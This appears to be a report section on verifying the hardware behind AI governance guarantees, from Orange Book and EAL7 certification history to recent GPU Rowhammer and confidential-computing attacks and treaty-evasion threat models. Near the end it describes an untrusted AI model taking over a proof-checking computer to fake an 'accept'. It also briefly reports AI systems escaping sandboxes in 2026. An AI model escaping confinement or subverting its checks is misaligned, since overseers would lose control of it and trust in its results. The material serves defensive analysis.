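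A fifth term in the sum bound could cover a successful attack. It would be the chance that somebody tries multiplied by the chance that they succeed, but nobody can measure either. The chance of an attempt depends on what the attacker stands to gain, and the chance of success can rise suddenly when a researcher publishes a new technique.

Engineers can combine proofs and hardware failure rates in an assurance case. It divides a main claim into smaller ones, supports each with evidence, and must explain why the smaller claims together establish the main one. For the claim that a guarantee processor never installs firmware without enough signatures, the case might include the following.

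| Claim | Evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule is the one both states want | Review by experts from each side | A degree of belief |
| The circuit and its program follow the rule | A proof, checked with two different tools | A strong belief about every copy |
| Random faults rarely affect the check | Measurements on a large fleet | A rate, with a margin of error |
| The factory built what the designers drew | Scans of randomly chosen chips | A limit on the share of altered chips |
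| Forcing a fault is difficult | Attempts by skilled attackers with physical access | A cost in time and equipment, for known methods |

The claim about forced faults doesn't yield a probability, so the main claim should not have an overall probability either. It should state the small chance of accidental failure and, separately, what equipment and how many months a known attack would take. Each state can then compare those requirements with what its rival could gain by cheating.

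It is still unusual for one case to cover both accidents and attacks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite efforts to integrate them. They also warn of "paper safety", where the case becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made. To avoid this, they recommend starting the case when the design starts and revising it until the last device goes out of service. For a guarantee processor, a new fault attack would then count as evidence against the case as soon as it became known, even if every deployed device still appeared to work.

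Somebody must then be able to act on it. When the Boeing 737 MAX proved unsafe, regulators grounded the fleet. Withdrawing guarantee processors would similarly mean either shutting down the data centres that depend on them or letting the accelerators run without enforcement. Two rival states are unlikely to agree on which to do during a crisis, so they would have to decide when they sign the agreement.

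## What security evaluation schemes have required of hardware, from Orange Book A1 to EAL7

Governments have certified computers for handling secrets since the 1980s, and for each scheme they have had to decide how much unproved hardware to accept. The strictest schemes require formal methods for the security policy and the design, but have relied on inspection, testing and laboratory attacks to check the finished circuit.

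### Class A1 of the Orange Book

The US Department of Defense issued its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. The foreword to the revised edition was signed on 26 December 1985, according to *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a list of the changes. The book graded systems from division D, the weakest, to A. The top class, A1, required the same security features as the class below it, B3, but better evidence that they worked.

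That evidence began with a formal model of the security policy. The best-known model, by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, deals with programs and files at different levels of secrecy. Write L(p) for the clearance of program p and L(f) for the classification of file f. The two main rules are

p may read f only if L(f) ≤ L(p)
p may write f only if L(p) ≤ L(f)

The reading rule stops a program with secret clearance from reading top-secret files. The writing rule stops a program with top-secret clearance from copying what it has read into an unclassified file.

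The developer then wrote a formal top-level specification of what the trusted computing base (TCB) does and showed that it was consistent with the model, using formal proof wherever tools existed. The developer also had to search for covert channels, which are ways of passing information that the model leaves out. For example, many systems refuse to change a file while another program is reading it. A top-secret program can open a shared file to signal a 1 or leave it closed to signal a 0, and an unclassified program can read the signal by repeatedly trying to write to the file. A1 required formal methods in this search, although informal ones were enough for channels that depend on timing. The developer could leave a channel open after justifying it. A1 also required trusted distribution, which meant that the hardware, firmware and software updates customers received had to match the master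 copies exactly.

Orange Book A1 required the specification to include hardware and firmware "if their properties are visible at the TCB interface". An instruction that programs use to request memory would qualify. The registers that translate a program's addresses into physical ones might not, because programs never see them. Internal mechanisms like these needed only a clear description. But a mistake in those registers could give one program access to another's memory, and the theorem about the specification would still be true.

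The implementation, hardware included, "must be informally shown to be consistent with" the formal specification. Installed systems also needed a way to "periodically validate the correct operation of the on-site hardware and firmware elements". Such a self-test finds broken parts but is much less likely to find a design mistake, because the people who write the test usually share the designers' understanding of the machine.

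The Orange Book left requirements stronger than A1 to future classes and described most of them as beyond the technology of the time. Those classes would extend proofs to the source code where feasible and admit only cleared staff to the design facility. Evaluations would also consider the compilers and "the correct functioning of the hardware/firmware on which the TCB will run". The Department of Defense once expected to add a class A2 with proofs about code, but never did.

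### SCOMP's proved design and tested hardware

Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) was the first system to earn an A1 rating. It was a minicomputer with an extra circuit, the Security Protection Module, that checked each program's access to memory and devices. Benzel (1984), in *Analysis of a kernel verification*, calls SCOMP the first commercially available operating system with a formal verification.

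Honeywell had considered early on whether to prove the hardware correct too. *Probabilistic Measures of Compromise* (Kilgore, 1976), a study for the US Air Force, compared ways to verify the planned machine. The hardware should do everything in its specification, and the design should be "closed", meaning that it does nothing else. Modern refinement proofs establish this second property. Kilgore found little sign that anyone could yet apply the proof methods that researchers were developing for software to this hardware, though they might eventually become viable. Kilgore recommended simulating the processor and the protection module instruction by instruction, then testing the real circuits, but conceded that exercising every element of the module was probably impractical, so these methods could not show that the design was closed.

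Honeywell's goal for random faults was that hardware failures should cause fewer than 0.000001 undetected security compromises per hour, or 1,000 FIT. A machine that just met this goal would have about an 8 per cent chance of at least one such compromise in ten years of continuous use. One fault on Kilgore's list would raise the limit on a program's memory region so that the region overlapped another user's.

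Kilgore also ranked the ways to estimate this rate by the confidence each would give. A manual analysis of each functional block would give more than 85 per cent confidence, and the most detailed fault simulation more than 99 per cent. Kilgore recommended the manual analysis because engineers could finish it while the design could still change, and at a fraction of the cost, but acknowledged that these percentages were among the study's most subjective elements. To detect changes made during manufacture, inspectors would compare each finished module with a reference unit or a photograph of one.

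These were plans for an early design, and Honeywell may have done more by the time of the official evaluation. Honeywell requested it in the summer of 1982, and the final report, *Secure Communications Processor STOP Release 2.1*, is dated 23 September 1985. The A1 rating meant that a formal specification of the system agreed with a formal security policy. It did not require a proof that the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of Pascal, the compiler or the protection module's circuits implemented that specification. *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1* (Padilla and Benzel, 1985) reports that the developers corrected every implementation flaw found in testing, but it does not guarantee that none remained.

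### What EAL7 requires

Each Orange Book class combined a set of security features with a standard of evidence. European governments, especially Britain's, objected that a simple device with excellent evidence fit no class. The Common Criteria, the international standard that followed, largely separates features from evidence. Its evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, grade only the evidence, while a separate document for each product lists the features.

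In the current edition, Common Criteria (2022), EAL7 is titled "Formally verified design and tested". The developer supplies a formal model of the security policy, a formal specification of the product's security functions and a formal description of its main subsystems, with proofs that they correspond. More detailed design documents may be semi-formal, meaning that they use a restricted notation with defined rules. Evaluators repeat the developer's tests and try to break the product as a highly capable attacker would.

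The developer must also map the entire implementation to the design. Under corrections issued in 2025, the Common Criteria define the implementation as the version "used to create the TSF itself without further design refinement" (the TSF is the product's security functions). For a program that is the source code, and for a chip it would be the RTL or the drawings from which engineers produce the circuit. The mapping shows which part of the implementation carries out which part of the design, but it need not be a proof. *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2020) accordingly classes EAL7 as formal for requirements, specification and design, and informal for implementation.

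A processor certified at EAL7, the highest level, could therefore have a proved high-level design and still mishandle an interrupt because of an error in its Verilog. The Ibex proof goes further than EAL7 requires on this point, but it provides no evidence about most of the other things EAL7 covers, such as secure delivery or resistance to a laboratory attack.

### Where the developer draws the boundary

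A Common Criteria certificate applies only to the target of evaluation, whose boundary the developer proposes. Everything outside that boundary is the operational environment, and the developer may simply list assumptions about it.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell the signature program, each with an EAL7 certificate. Alder certifies only the software and assumes that the processor executes instructions correctly. Birch includes its processor, so it has to describe the processor's design formally, map the RTL to that design and let a laboratory attack the chip. If a faulty branch instruction lets forged requests through on both products, Alder's certificate is still accurate because it assumed a working processor, whereas Birch's evaluators have missed a flaw. A customer who looked only at the EAL level would have thought the two products were equally well supported.

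The requirements for separation kernels, small operating systems that isolate programs on one computer, are a compromise between these positions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber security robustness of an embedded computing system with trusted computing measures* says that products for higher-risk environments generally need some of their hardware inside the target. The Information Assurance Directorate's *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007) sets out a separate class of evidence for the hardware platform, consisting of a definition, a specification, conformance tests, security tests and a vulnerability assessment. The platform is therefore examined much more closely than if it were simply assumed to be sound, but mainly through testing.

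Green Hills Software certified its INTEGRITY-178B kernel against this profile at EAL6+. The plus sign means the evaluation included something beyond the standard package. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) lists one version of one circuit board and one processor, the PowerPC 750CXe. Anyone who moves the kernel to a newer chip has to do without the certificate or pay for more evaluation.

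### Smart cards and data diodes

The evaluation of a smart-card chip has to cover the hardware, because the card's owner may be the attacker. Laboratories try to extract the keys by measuring the chip's power consumption, disturbing its supply voltage and firing lasers at its circuits. One such chip, the FM1280, held an EAL5+ certificate under Norway's scheme from July 2018 to July 2023, according to records collected by sec-certs. EAL5 requires only semi-formal design documents, so most of the confidence in such a chip comes from tests and attempted attacks.

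Data diodes have reached EAL7 itself, because a one-way link has such a simple job. Let x be everything that arrives from the sending network and y everything the receiving network does, and let Out(x, y) be what the sending network can observe. The security requirement is essentially

Out(x, y) = Out(x, y′) for all x, y and y′

or, in words, nothing on the receiving side affects what the sending side observes. Designers can achieve this by putting a light source at one end of a fibre and only a detector at the other. The argument then depends on a few components and some elementary physics, not on billions of possible states.

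The Dutch company Fox-IT held an EAL7 certificate for its Fort Fox diode from June 2010 to September 2019, according to sec-certs. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Common Criteria Scheme Archived Certified Product List* shows a later version certified at EAL4, with the most demanding level of vulnerability analysis added, from March 2020 to March 2025. The later version was still evaluated against the toughest attacks but no longer needed a formal design, which suggests that at least one maker of very secure hardware no longer found the formal documents worth producing. The Danish company Arbit, by contrast, obtained an EAL7+ certificate for its diode from Germany's federal security office. Arbit has since announced a recertification, which it says applies to the hardware platform.

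The FM1280's certificate and Fox-IT's later one each lasted exactly five years. Evidence that a chip resists laboratory attacks gets weaker as the attacks improve, whereas a correct proof doesn't expire. A guarantee processor enforcing a treaty for ten years would therefore need at least one new round of attack testing in that time, even if its design never changed.

High levels also count for less abroad. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, a certificate at EAL3 or above normally counts as only EAL2 in other countries that belong to the international recognition agreement. Products that meet a jointly developed profile are an exception, but those profiles go no higher than EAL4. Governments have thus kept the right to judge products at the highest levels for themselves.

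### Physical protection under FIPS 140-3

The American standard for cryptographic devices, FIPS 140-3, took effect in 2019 and takes most of its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. At level 4, the highest of its four levels, a device needs an enclosure that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases unprotected keys. The device must also shut down or erase its keys when the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range, and resist deliberately induced faults. FlexHEG's secure enclosure would use much the same defences.

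The developer of a level 4 device must annotate the design with the conditions that should hold when each component starts and finishes its work. These annotations could be used in a correctness proof, but the standard does not require one. Nor can anyone tell from the level what the device's rules are. A guarantee processor could pass every physical test at level 4 and still miscount the operations in a training run.

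| Scheme | Formal documents | Evidence about the physical hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Orange Book A1 | Policy model and top-level specification | Informal comparison with the specification, tests, self-checks on site |
| EAL7, chip inside the target | Policy model, security functions and main subsystems | Mapping of the RTL or drawings to the design, tests, laboratory attacks |
| EAL7, chip outside the target | The same, for the software only | Possibly none, if the developer assumes that the chip works |
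| FIPS 140-3 level 4 | A finite-state model, with no correctness proof | Tests of the enclosure, its sensors, key erasure and fault resistance |

### Was this prudence or a lack of tools?

Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI, defended the emphasis on design in the Orange Book's day. He thought proving everything from the ions up to the application was untenable, because the vendor would be several versions ahead before anyone finished. He also thought proofs about the code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, so looking for flaws in the design would bring results soonest.

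Experience from two American programmes partly supports him. In LOCK, a secure computer project, formal work uncovered 68 per cent of the flaws detected in the most critical security mechanisms. But in another programme, SMG, only 14 per cent of all detected flaws were of a kind that formal methods could find. SMG's formal team found 19 per cent of the flaws, so it must have found some by reading the design closely rather than by proof. Certifiers with a limited budget had good reason to spend much of it on tests. For smart cards, a proof about the Verilog also does not protect the chip from laser attacks.

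Robert Boyer and J Moore, who developed an influential automatic theorem prover, argued in 1985 that a system with a verified design deserves no trust until someone has shown that the running program implements that design. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while another separately wrote the formal specification.

The people who drafted the early criteria did not regard hardware proofs as pointless. G. H. Nibaldi of the Mitre Corporation, who proposed a scale of security levels in 1979, wanted formal verification at the top to extend to the hardware mechanisms that enforce security, but expected this to remain out of reach throughout the 1980s. One of the few successful code verification projects of the time managed perhaps two to six lines per person per working day. At that rate, SCOMP's 10,000-line kernel alone would have taken

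10,000 / 6 ≈ 1,700 to 10,000 / 2 = 5,000 working days

or roughly 7 to 20 person-years, and fewer than 200 people had the skills. By the late 1980s, researchers in Texas had set out to build a small computer with a proof for each layer, including the processor, but the certification classes did not follow.

Money was part of the reason. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMPs and never broke even. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with B3, and Honeywell gave up the formal work. Digital Equipment Corporation developed a secure kernel for its VAX computers and got as far as outside trials, but cancelled it because too few customers would pay for it.

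So the certifiers' record is weak evidence that a small processor doesn't need a proof. They judged the proofs of their time too expensive for systems that few people bought. The Ibex proof shows that verifying a small commercial core is now practical, and Neumann's worry about constant change applies less to a finished chip. The case for testing hardware with laboratory attacks is as strong as ever.

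### Requirements for AI chips

No certification scheme for AI chips published in 2025 or 2026 appears to require a proof down to the RTL, let alone the gates. Neither the Chip Security Act nor the flexHEG reports would require such a proof.

Two states that wanted more assurance could use the Common Criteria rather than write an entirely new standard. The Criteria allow a profile to define extra assurance requirements, as the separation kernel profile did for hardware platforms. A profile for guarantee processors could include the processor, its firmware and the interlock in the target of evaluation, and require a proof that the RTL implements the ISA and does not leak the signing key through timing. Each state's own laboratory could rerun that proof and attack sample chips, so neither state would have to accept the other's certificate.

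## Is hardware the weakest link in the assurance chain?

Since 2025, university researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of server processors and GPUs, in one case with a module that cost less than 50 euros. Researchers who study verified software have also found serious bugs, mostly in the unverified code around it. Whether hardware or software is the more urgent problem depends on who is attacking, what they can physically access and what the chip is supposed to guarantee.

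### Bit flips in GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks flip bits in memory. *GPUHammer* (2025), from the University of Toronto, extended them from ordinary computer memory to Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. The flipped bits damaged an AI model's weights and made the model less accurate. Error correction stopped the attack, and Nvidia advised owners to switch it on.

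With error correction on, the GPU appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. This lets it correct one flipped bit and detect two. Any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits, so a pattern with three flips may be only one bit away from a different valid pattern. In that case, the circuit flips a fourth bit while trying to correct the error and passes on wrong data without a warning.

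Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a much more intense attack. *GPUHammer* had produced about 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000. The new attack produced 114,488 on the same type of card and 377,552 on an A5000, both measured with error correction off. If the flips fall at random among N protected words, with an average of λ per word, about Nλ²/2 words will have two flips. The researchers tested a quarter of a gigabyte on the A5000, or about 16.8 million words, and caused 94,388 flips. This gives

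λ ≈ 94,388 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.0056
Nλ²/2 ≈ 265

and they actually found 306 double flips, along with two triple flips. At 16 flips per gigabyte, the same formula gives an expected 0.0000005 double flips. Error correction had looked sufficient because the number of uncorrectable errors grows with the square of the flip rate, and the early attacks were weak.

Lin and colleagues then took over a computer whose A6000 had error correction switched on. They needed only permission to run ordinary programs on the GPU. Preparation took about four days and the attack under two minutes. One undetected error was enough, even when the computer restricted which parts of main memory the GPU could reach. Detected errors were also useful when that restriction was off, because the GPU kept running for about ten milliseconds after detecting them.

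Nvidia has no complete fix for the affected cards. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, passes on Nvidia's advice to combine error correction with memory isolation and to watch for unusual errors. OSG also warns that a driver update alone is not enough. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), the researchers think a full fix requires new hardware.

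The large accelerators that train AI models use high-bandwidth memory, and Lin and colleagues have so far caused no flips on the cards they tested with that memory. But they warn that a triple flip would be just as dangerous on Nvidia's A100 server GPU, if someone found a way to cause one, because the A100 relies on the same class of error correction.

### Cheap devices on the memory bus

Confidential computing is meant to protect a program from the people who run the machine. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's memory, and the processor signs a report, called an attestation, about what is running. Several designs for verifying AI models depend on these features. *PAL*M* (2026), for example, attests properties of generative models. It assumes that TDX and Nvidia's H100 work correctly, and it excludes physical attacks.

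Those attacks have become very cheap. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a memory module and its socket and records the traffic. Earlier work had priced such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system. Schneier (2025) says in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes.

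Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign reports for machines with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's checks while running work unprotected, by presenting another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. In a related attack, Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used a 50-euro module to extract sensitive data from protected servers.

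*TEE.fail* exploits a property of the encryption that its designers chose. If E(a, x) is the encrypted form of data x at address a, then

E(a, x) = E(a, x′) exactly when x = x′

so someone who watches the memory bus can tell when the same data appears again, without knowing the key. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this, but protected only 512 megabytes, while the server version supports up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption.

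De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, went further with a small device that makes the memory discard selected writes. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot detect that it is out of date. This works like the replayed request in the signature program, but inside a computer's memory. On Intel TDX, the researchers used it to forge attestations. The attacker needs both the device and control of the server (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

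Intel and AMD do not claim to stop attackers who have physical access. They expect the data centre's operator to guard the building. That is reasonable for a bank that trusts its cloud provider, but it gives no assurance to an inspector who suspects the operator.

### Side channels and firmware

Some attacks on the same products require only software. *SKYFALL* describes a side channel in AMD processors, which guess where in the cache a piece of data will be before they have fully checked its address. Privileged software on the host can exploit wrong guesses to recover data from a protected virtual machine. AMD's countermeasures against an earlier attack of this kind left gaps.

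*Mior* (2026) describes an attack on the start-up of AMD's memory protection. During start-up, a security processor inside the chip fills in a table recording who owns each page of memory. The attacker, who controls the host's software, reroutes those writes to another device. The start-up checks still pass, but the protection never takes effect, so the host can read a customer's memory or forge attestations. AMD can probably fix this with new firmware, since the fault is in how the system configures itself, but at least one earlier attack corrupted the same routing.

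Firmware has also failed at the signature program's own task, checking signatures. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure hash when checking signatures on microcode, the code that controls a processor's internal operations. As a result, someone with administrator rights could load malicious microcode on a machine with SEV-SNP. AMD released an update.

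Servers also contain a management controller, a separate small computer that lets administrators restart the machine or replace its software remotely. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in the firmware that the company AMI makes for some of these controllers. Attackers who could reach an affected controller over the network could bypass its login and gain full control of the server without special equipment. AMI issued a fix, but the American cybersecurity agency CISA reported in June that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

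AI clusters add their own management software. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer who rents some of the GPUs in an Nvidia B300 system can verify that those GPUs are in confidential mode, but cannot yet verify which program configures the connections between GPUs or where those connections lead.

| Source | What failed | What the attacker needed | Guarantee lost | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
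| Lin and colleagues | Memory cells and their error correction | Permission to run programs on the GPU | Isolation from other users and the host | Settings reduce the risk, but the memory stays vulnerable |
| Chuang and colleagues | Encryption that reveals repeated data | Physical access, control of the operating system, under $1,000 | Secrecy of the attestation key | None through microcode |
| De Meulemeester and colleagues | No check that memory is up to date | Physical access, control of the server, a low-cost device | Integrity of protected memory, and genuine attestations on Intel TDX | Requires encryption that also detects old data |
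| *SKYFALL* | Cache prediction | Privileged software | Secrecy of protected memory | Earlier countermeasures left gaps |
| *Mior* | Start-up of memory protection | Control of the host's software | Secrecy, integrity and genuine attestations | Probably new firmware |

A proof like the one for Ibex, which shows that a core performs the right memory operations, would not have prevented any attack in this table. Rowhammer depends on physics that no circuit description includes. Preventing the other four would have required theorems about what an observer of the memory bus can learn, whether old data can pass as new, what the cache reveals, and whether the protection is in force after start-up. Designers could have stated all four theorems in digital terms. Anyone who tried to prove that the memory bus leaks nothing would have discovered the repeated patterns at once, but Intel had decided not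 to promise this property.

### Bugs around verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems whose code had machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and is supposed to keep them consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of reading code and testing.

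Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One server crashed when it received half of a request, because its code relied on the operating system always delivering requests in one piece. Another bug let a client hide additional commands inside a single request. Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could make the tools accept incorrect programs. The remaining two bugs were in specifications. The specification for one system, IronFleet, did not require the server to carry out a repeated request only once. The researchers changed seven lines to switch off the code that prevented repeats, and the program still passed verification.

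The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, even though such protocols are notoriously hard to get right and mature unverified systems have many bugs in theirs. The 16 bugs they did find were in other parts of the systems, typically a few hundred lines long, and a testing kit they built could detect 13 of them.

The study by Fonseca and colleagues excluded hardware bugs, so it can't show whether hardware or software is the weaker link. It does show that errors are concentrated where verified parts of a system meet unverified ones. The buffer overflow that kirancodes found in Lean's runtime fits this pattern.

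Attestation has a comparable problem above the hardware, in the protocol that is supposed to connect a customer securely to an attested machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert the connection to a compromised machine while the customer checks the attestation of a genuine one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Flawless hardware would not prevent it either, because the protocol establishes which software is running but not which machine the customer is connected to.

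In two incidents from the summer of 2026, AI systems escaped confinement through software, without needing a hardware flaw. The Next Web mentions that a Chinese model broke out of its sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute and that OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking exercise.

### Is the world harder to model than the chip?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of guaranteed safe AI who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, places the main difficulty in the world model rather than the hardware. Someone who proves an AI system safe relative to a world model still has to convince everyone that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time analysing the threats directly, and thinks it would take about a thousand more years of microbiology to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless.

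In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance lander. Engineers verified its software before it went to Mars, but their proof covered only the program, so it could not guarantee a safe landing or even rule out a defective transistor in the lander's computer. Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in a proof.

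Hatfield-Dodds does not discuss chips, but the argument also applies to them. Suppose an assessor estimates a 20 per cent chance of a serious mistake in the model of which sequences are dangerous, and a 1 per cent chance of one in the synthesiser's processor. The total risk is at most the sum, 21 per cent, and a perfect processor would lower that limit only to 20 per cent. Money spent on verified circuits would be largely wasted until biologists had a better model.

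The chip can also be the larger source of doubt. The rule that a guarantee processor installs only firmware with two valid signatures hardly depends on biology or human behaviour. If the doubt about that rule is 0.1 per cent and the doubt about the chip is 1 per cent, most of the risk comes from the chip. The critics are therefore right about ambitious claims, such as that an AI will never cause harm, but much less right about the narrow rules that a gate or recorder enforces.

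Nora Ammann answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, mainly by arguing that a world model can be imprecise and still be sound. A model that only bounds the temperature below 50 degrees is useful if the bound always holds, even though it doesn't predict the temperature. In the notation used earlier, the model's set of possible steps M can be far larger than P, the set of steps the real system can take, as long as M contains all of P.

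Ammann applies this to viruses. It would be enough to check each protein in the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, and to forbid any sequence that might help a virus enter a cell. Nobody would have to simulate a whole human body. The rule would also ban some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts. Checking proteins this way is a much easier problem than the one Hatfield-Dodds describes, although Ammann concedes that the full scheme is beyond current abilities. Because the test is designed for viruses, it also leaves out other dangers and could, for example, pass a gene that makes an ordinary bacterium produce a toxin.

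Ammann's second defence is a runtime monitor with a cautious backup, which helps only if the backup takes over fast enough. The A6000 detected the memory corruption and stopped within about ten milliseconds, but the attackers needed less than one millisecond to take over the host.

Ammann also limits the goal of guaranteed safe AI to containing a powerful system and extracting useful work from it, in areas such as power grids and supply chains, and does not see it as a promising way to make chatbots safe. In response to Dickson's question about the machine in front of us, Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication supported by hardware such as flexHEG, and agrees that people would then have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. This reply to the critics therefore depends on the chip, which is part of the physical world and so subject to the mismatch between model and world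 that Dickson describes. Rowhammer is an example of that mismatch.

### Will an attacker go for the unproved layer?

Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal for provably compliant hardware, draws the opposite lesson from such mismatches. In reply to the critics, he accepts that testing gives good estimates when a system's future use resembles its tests, but he argues that an attacker deliberately looks for the odd case that no test included. Such attackers are still scarce because the work takes great skill, he says, but AI will make that skill widely available. He concludes that every system, software or hardware, will need a proof of security.

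Recent attacks support this argument, since in two cases attackers responded to a defence by targeting something it didn't cover. After researchers had used encrypted memory to spy on protected virtual machines, AMD stopped the host's software from seeing that memory. Chuang and colleagues then read it from the memory bus and extracted signing keys again. Nvidia's error correction stopped one Rowhammer attack, which led attackers to develop a stronger one.

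But attackers look for the easiest way in, and some unproved layers are hard to attack. After AMD's change, anyone who wanted the encrypted data had to get inside the building. Before, they could have worked over a network from another country. The change made most of AMD's customers substantially safer, even without a proof about the memory bus.

There is also no bottom layer that a proof can fully cover. Omohundro's example of what better engineering should prevent was the container ship that lost power and destroyed Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in 2024. A commenter objected that nobody could prove from basic physics that a ship will keep its power, and that the proof is trivial on a circuit diagram only because the diagram leaves out power supply failures. Omohundro replied that engineers can bound the probability of a failure and limit the damage. This is sensible, but such a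 bound is a weaker claim than proof and depends on measurements.

### Cheapest routes and added failure rates

"Weakest link" describes an attacker who needs only one way in. An attack may take several steps. *TEE.fail*, for instance, requires both physical access and control of the operating system. If cᵢ is the cost of step i, the attacker pays

minimum over all routes of (the sum of cᵢ along the route)

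Suppose an attacker could disable a gate for $5,000 with a stolen password, or for $50,000 by attacking its processor. A proof that raised the cost of the processor attack to $50 million would not make the gate any safer until somebody fixed the password problem. A locked door, however, can block a whole group of hardware attacks without any change to the chip.

Random faults occur regardless of which component is weakest. Their rates add up, so reducing any of them helps in proportion to the size of the reduction. An accelerator that contributes 500 silent errors per billion hours is worth improving even if the software contributes 5,000. The largest contributor is therefore not a weakest link that must be fixed before other improvements matter, and engineers should start wherever a given amount of money removes the most failures.

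The number of devices matters too. Attacking n devices costs roughly

F + n × v

where F is the cost of developing the attack and v the cost of repeating it on each device. A firmware bug may have a high F, but v is close to zero if the attacker can exploit it over a network. Opening a sealed enclosure has a high v, which matters much more to someone evading a limit on training than to a thief who needs one copy of a model's weights.

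The answer therefore differs for each of the four hardware roles, and within each role it also depends on whether the person who has the machine wants the guarantee to fail.

| Role | Likely weak point if the holder is honest | Likely weak point if the holder is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | The statement of the theorem | The holder's report of the result, unless others repeat the check |
| Gate | The rule it enforces | A way around the gate, or a fault forced at the right moment |
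| Recorder | Events that the log doesn't cover | The signing key and the measurements |
| Workload | The AI model's behaviour, then random faults | A different model or machine doing the work |

### A developer checking proofs in its own building

Suppose an AI company does not fully trust its newest model. It asks the model to write a program that controls access to the company's servers, together with a proof that the program is secure, and checks the proof in its own building.

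The company has no reason to attach a device to its own memory modules, and the model cannot physically tamper with them. This rules out most physical attacks, except those by a dishonest employee. The checker has no secret key, so an attacker would learn nothing valuable from side channels.

The model might still attack through software. If it can run code on the computer that checks the proof, it could take over the machine, as Lin and colleagues did from an ordinary GPU program, and change the answer from "reject" to "accept" without needing a false proof that looks valid. The remedy is to check the proof on a separate computer that runs nothing else and is not connected to the model's cluster. Adding a second such computer, with a different processor and an independently written checker, would catch most random faults and many bugs in the first. The two machines might cost a few thousand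 dollars, whereas verifying Ibex and its variant took about three years.

In this case, the main remaining weakness is the theorem's statement, not the hardware. If the statement doesn't cover replayed requests, as IronFleet's specification doesn't, both computers will accept a program that permits them. Two engineers who spend a week reading the statement and testing whether it excludes deliberately broken programs would probably improve security more than a verified processor would. Anyone who has the program and the proof can repeat the check, so outsiders don't have to take the company's word for the result.

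### A state that wants to break a treaty

Suppose a state has agreed not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations, but secretly wants to. It owns the chips and the building, employs skilled engineers and has years to work. Its 10,000 registered accelerators could reach the limit in about 58 days at full speed.

If the treaty relied on today's confidential computing, hardware would be by far the weakest link. Buying 10,000 unregistered accelerators at $30,000 each would cost the state $300 million, whereas a device like the one in *TEE.fail* costs under $1,000, and a single extracted key can sign reports for any number of machines. An inspector could insist on a list of approved processors, each with its own key. The state would then have to extract 10,000 keys, but if each took the three minutes that Schneier mentions, the work would take 500 hours.

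Chuang and colleagues report that, since *TEE.fail*, several services have begun to verify that a processor is in a secure cloud data centre before they trust it. This doesn't help in the treaty case, because the suspected state runs the data centre. The state could also use the diversion attack on attestation, keeping one compliant machine to answer the inspectors while it ran the real work on another.

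FlexHEG is designed for this opponent. Its sealed enclosure and occasional inspections are meant to make every physical attack slow and risky, and to force the attacker to repeat it on each device. A natural target is for defeating the enclosure to cost more than about $30,000 per accelerator, including the risk of being caught. Above that, the state would do better to buy unregistered chips, and the register of who owns which chips becomes the weakest link.

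An enclosure does not protect against a mistake in the guarantee processor's logic or firmware. If the state found a sequence of messages that made the operation counter skip, it could use that sequence on all 10,000 devices without opening any of them. Even if the search cost $5 million, that would be only $500 per device. A proof about the small processor and its program can rule out this kind of flaw, provided the theorem also covers resets, start-up and everything an attacker can send. The theorem would not cover the accelerator's own counters.
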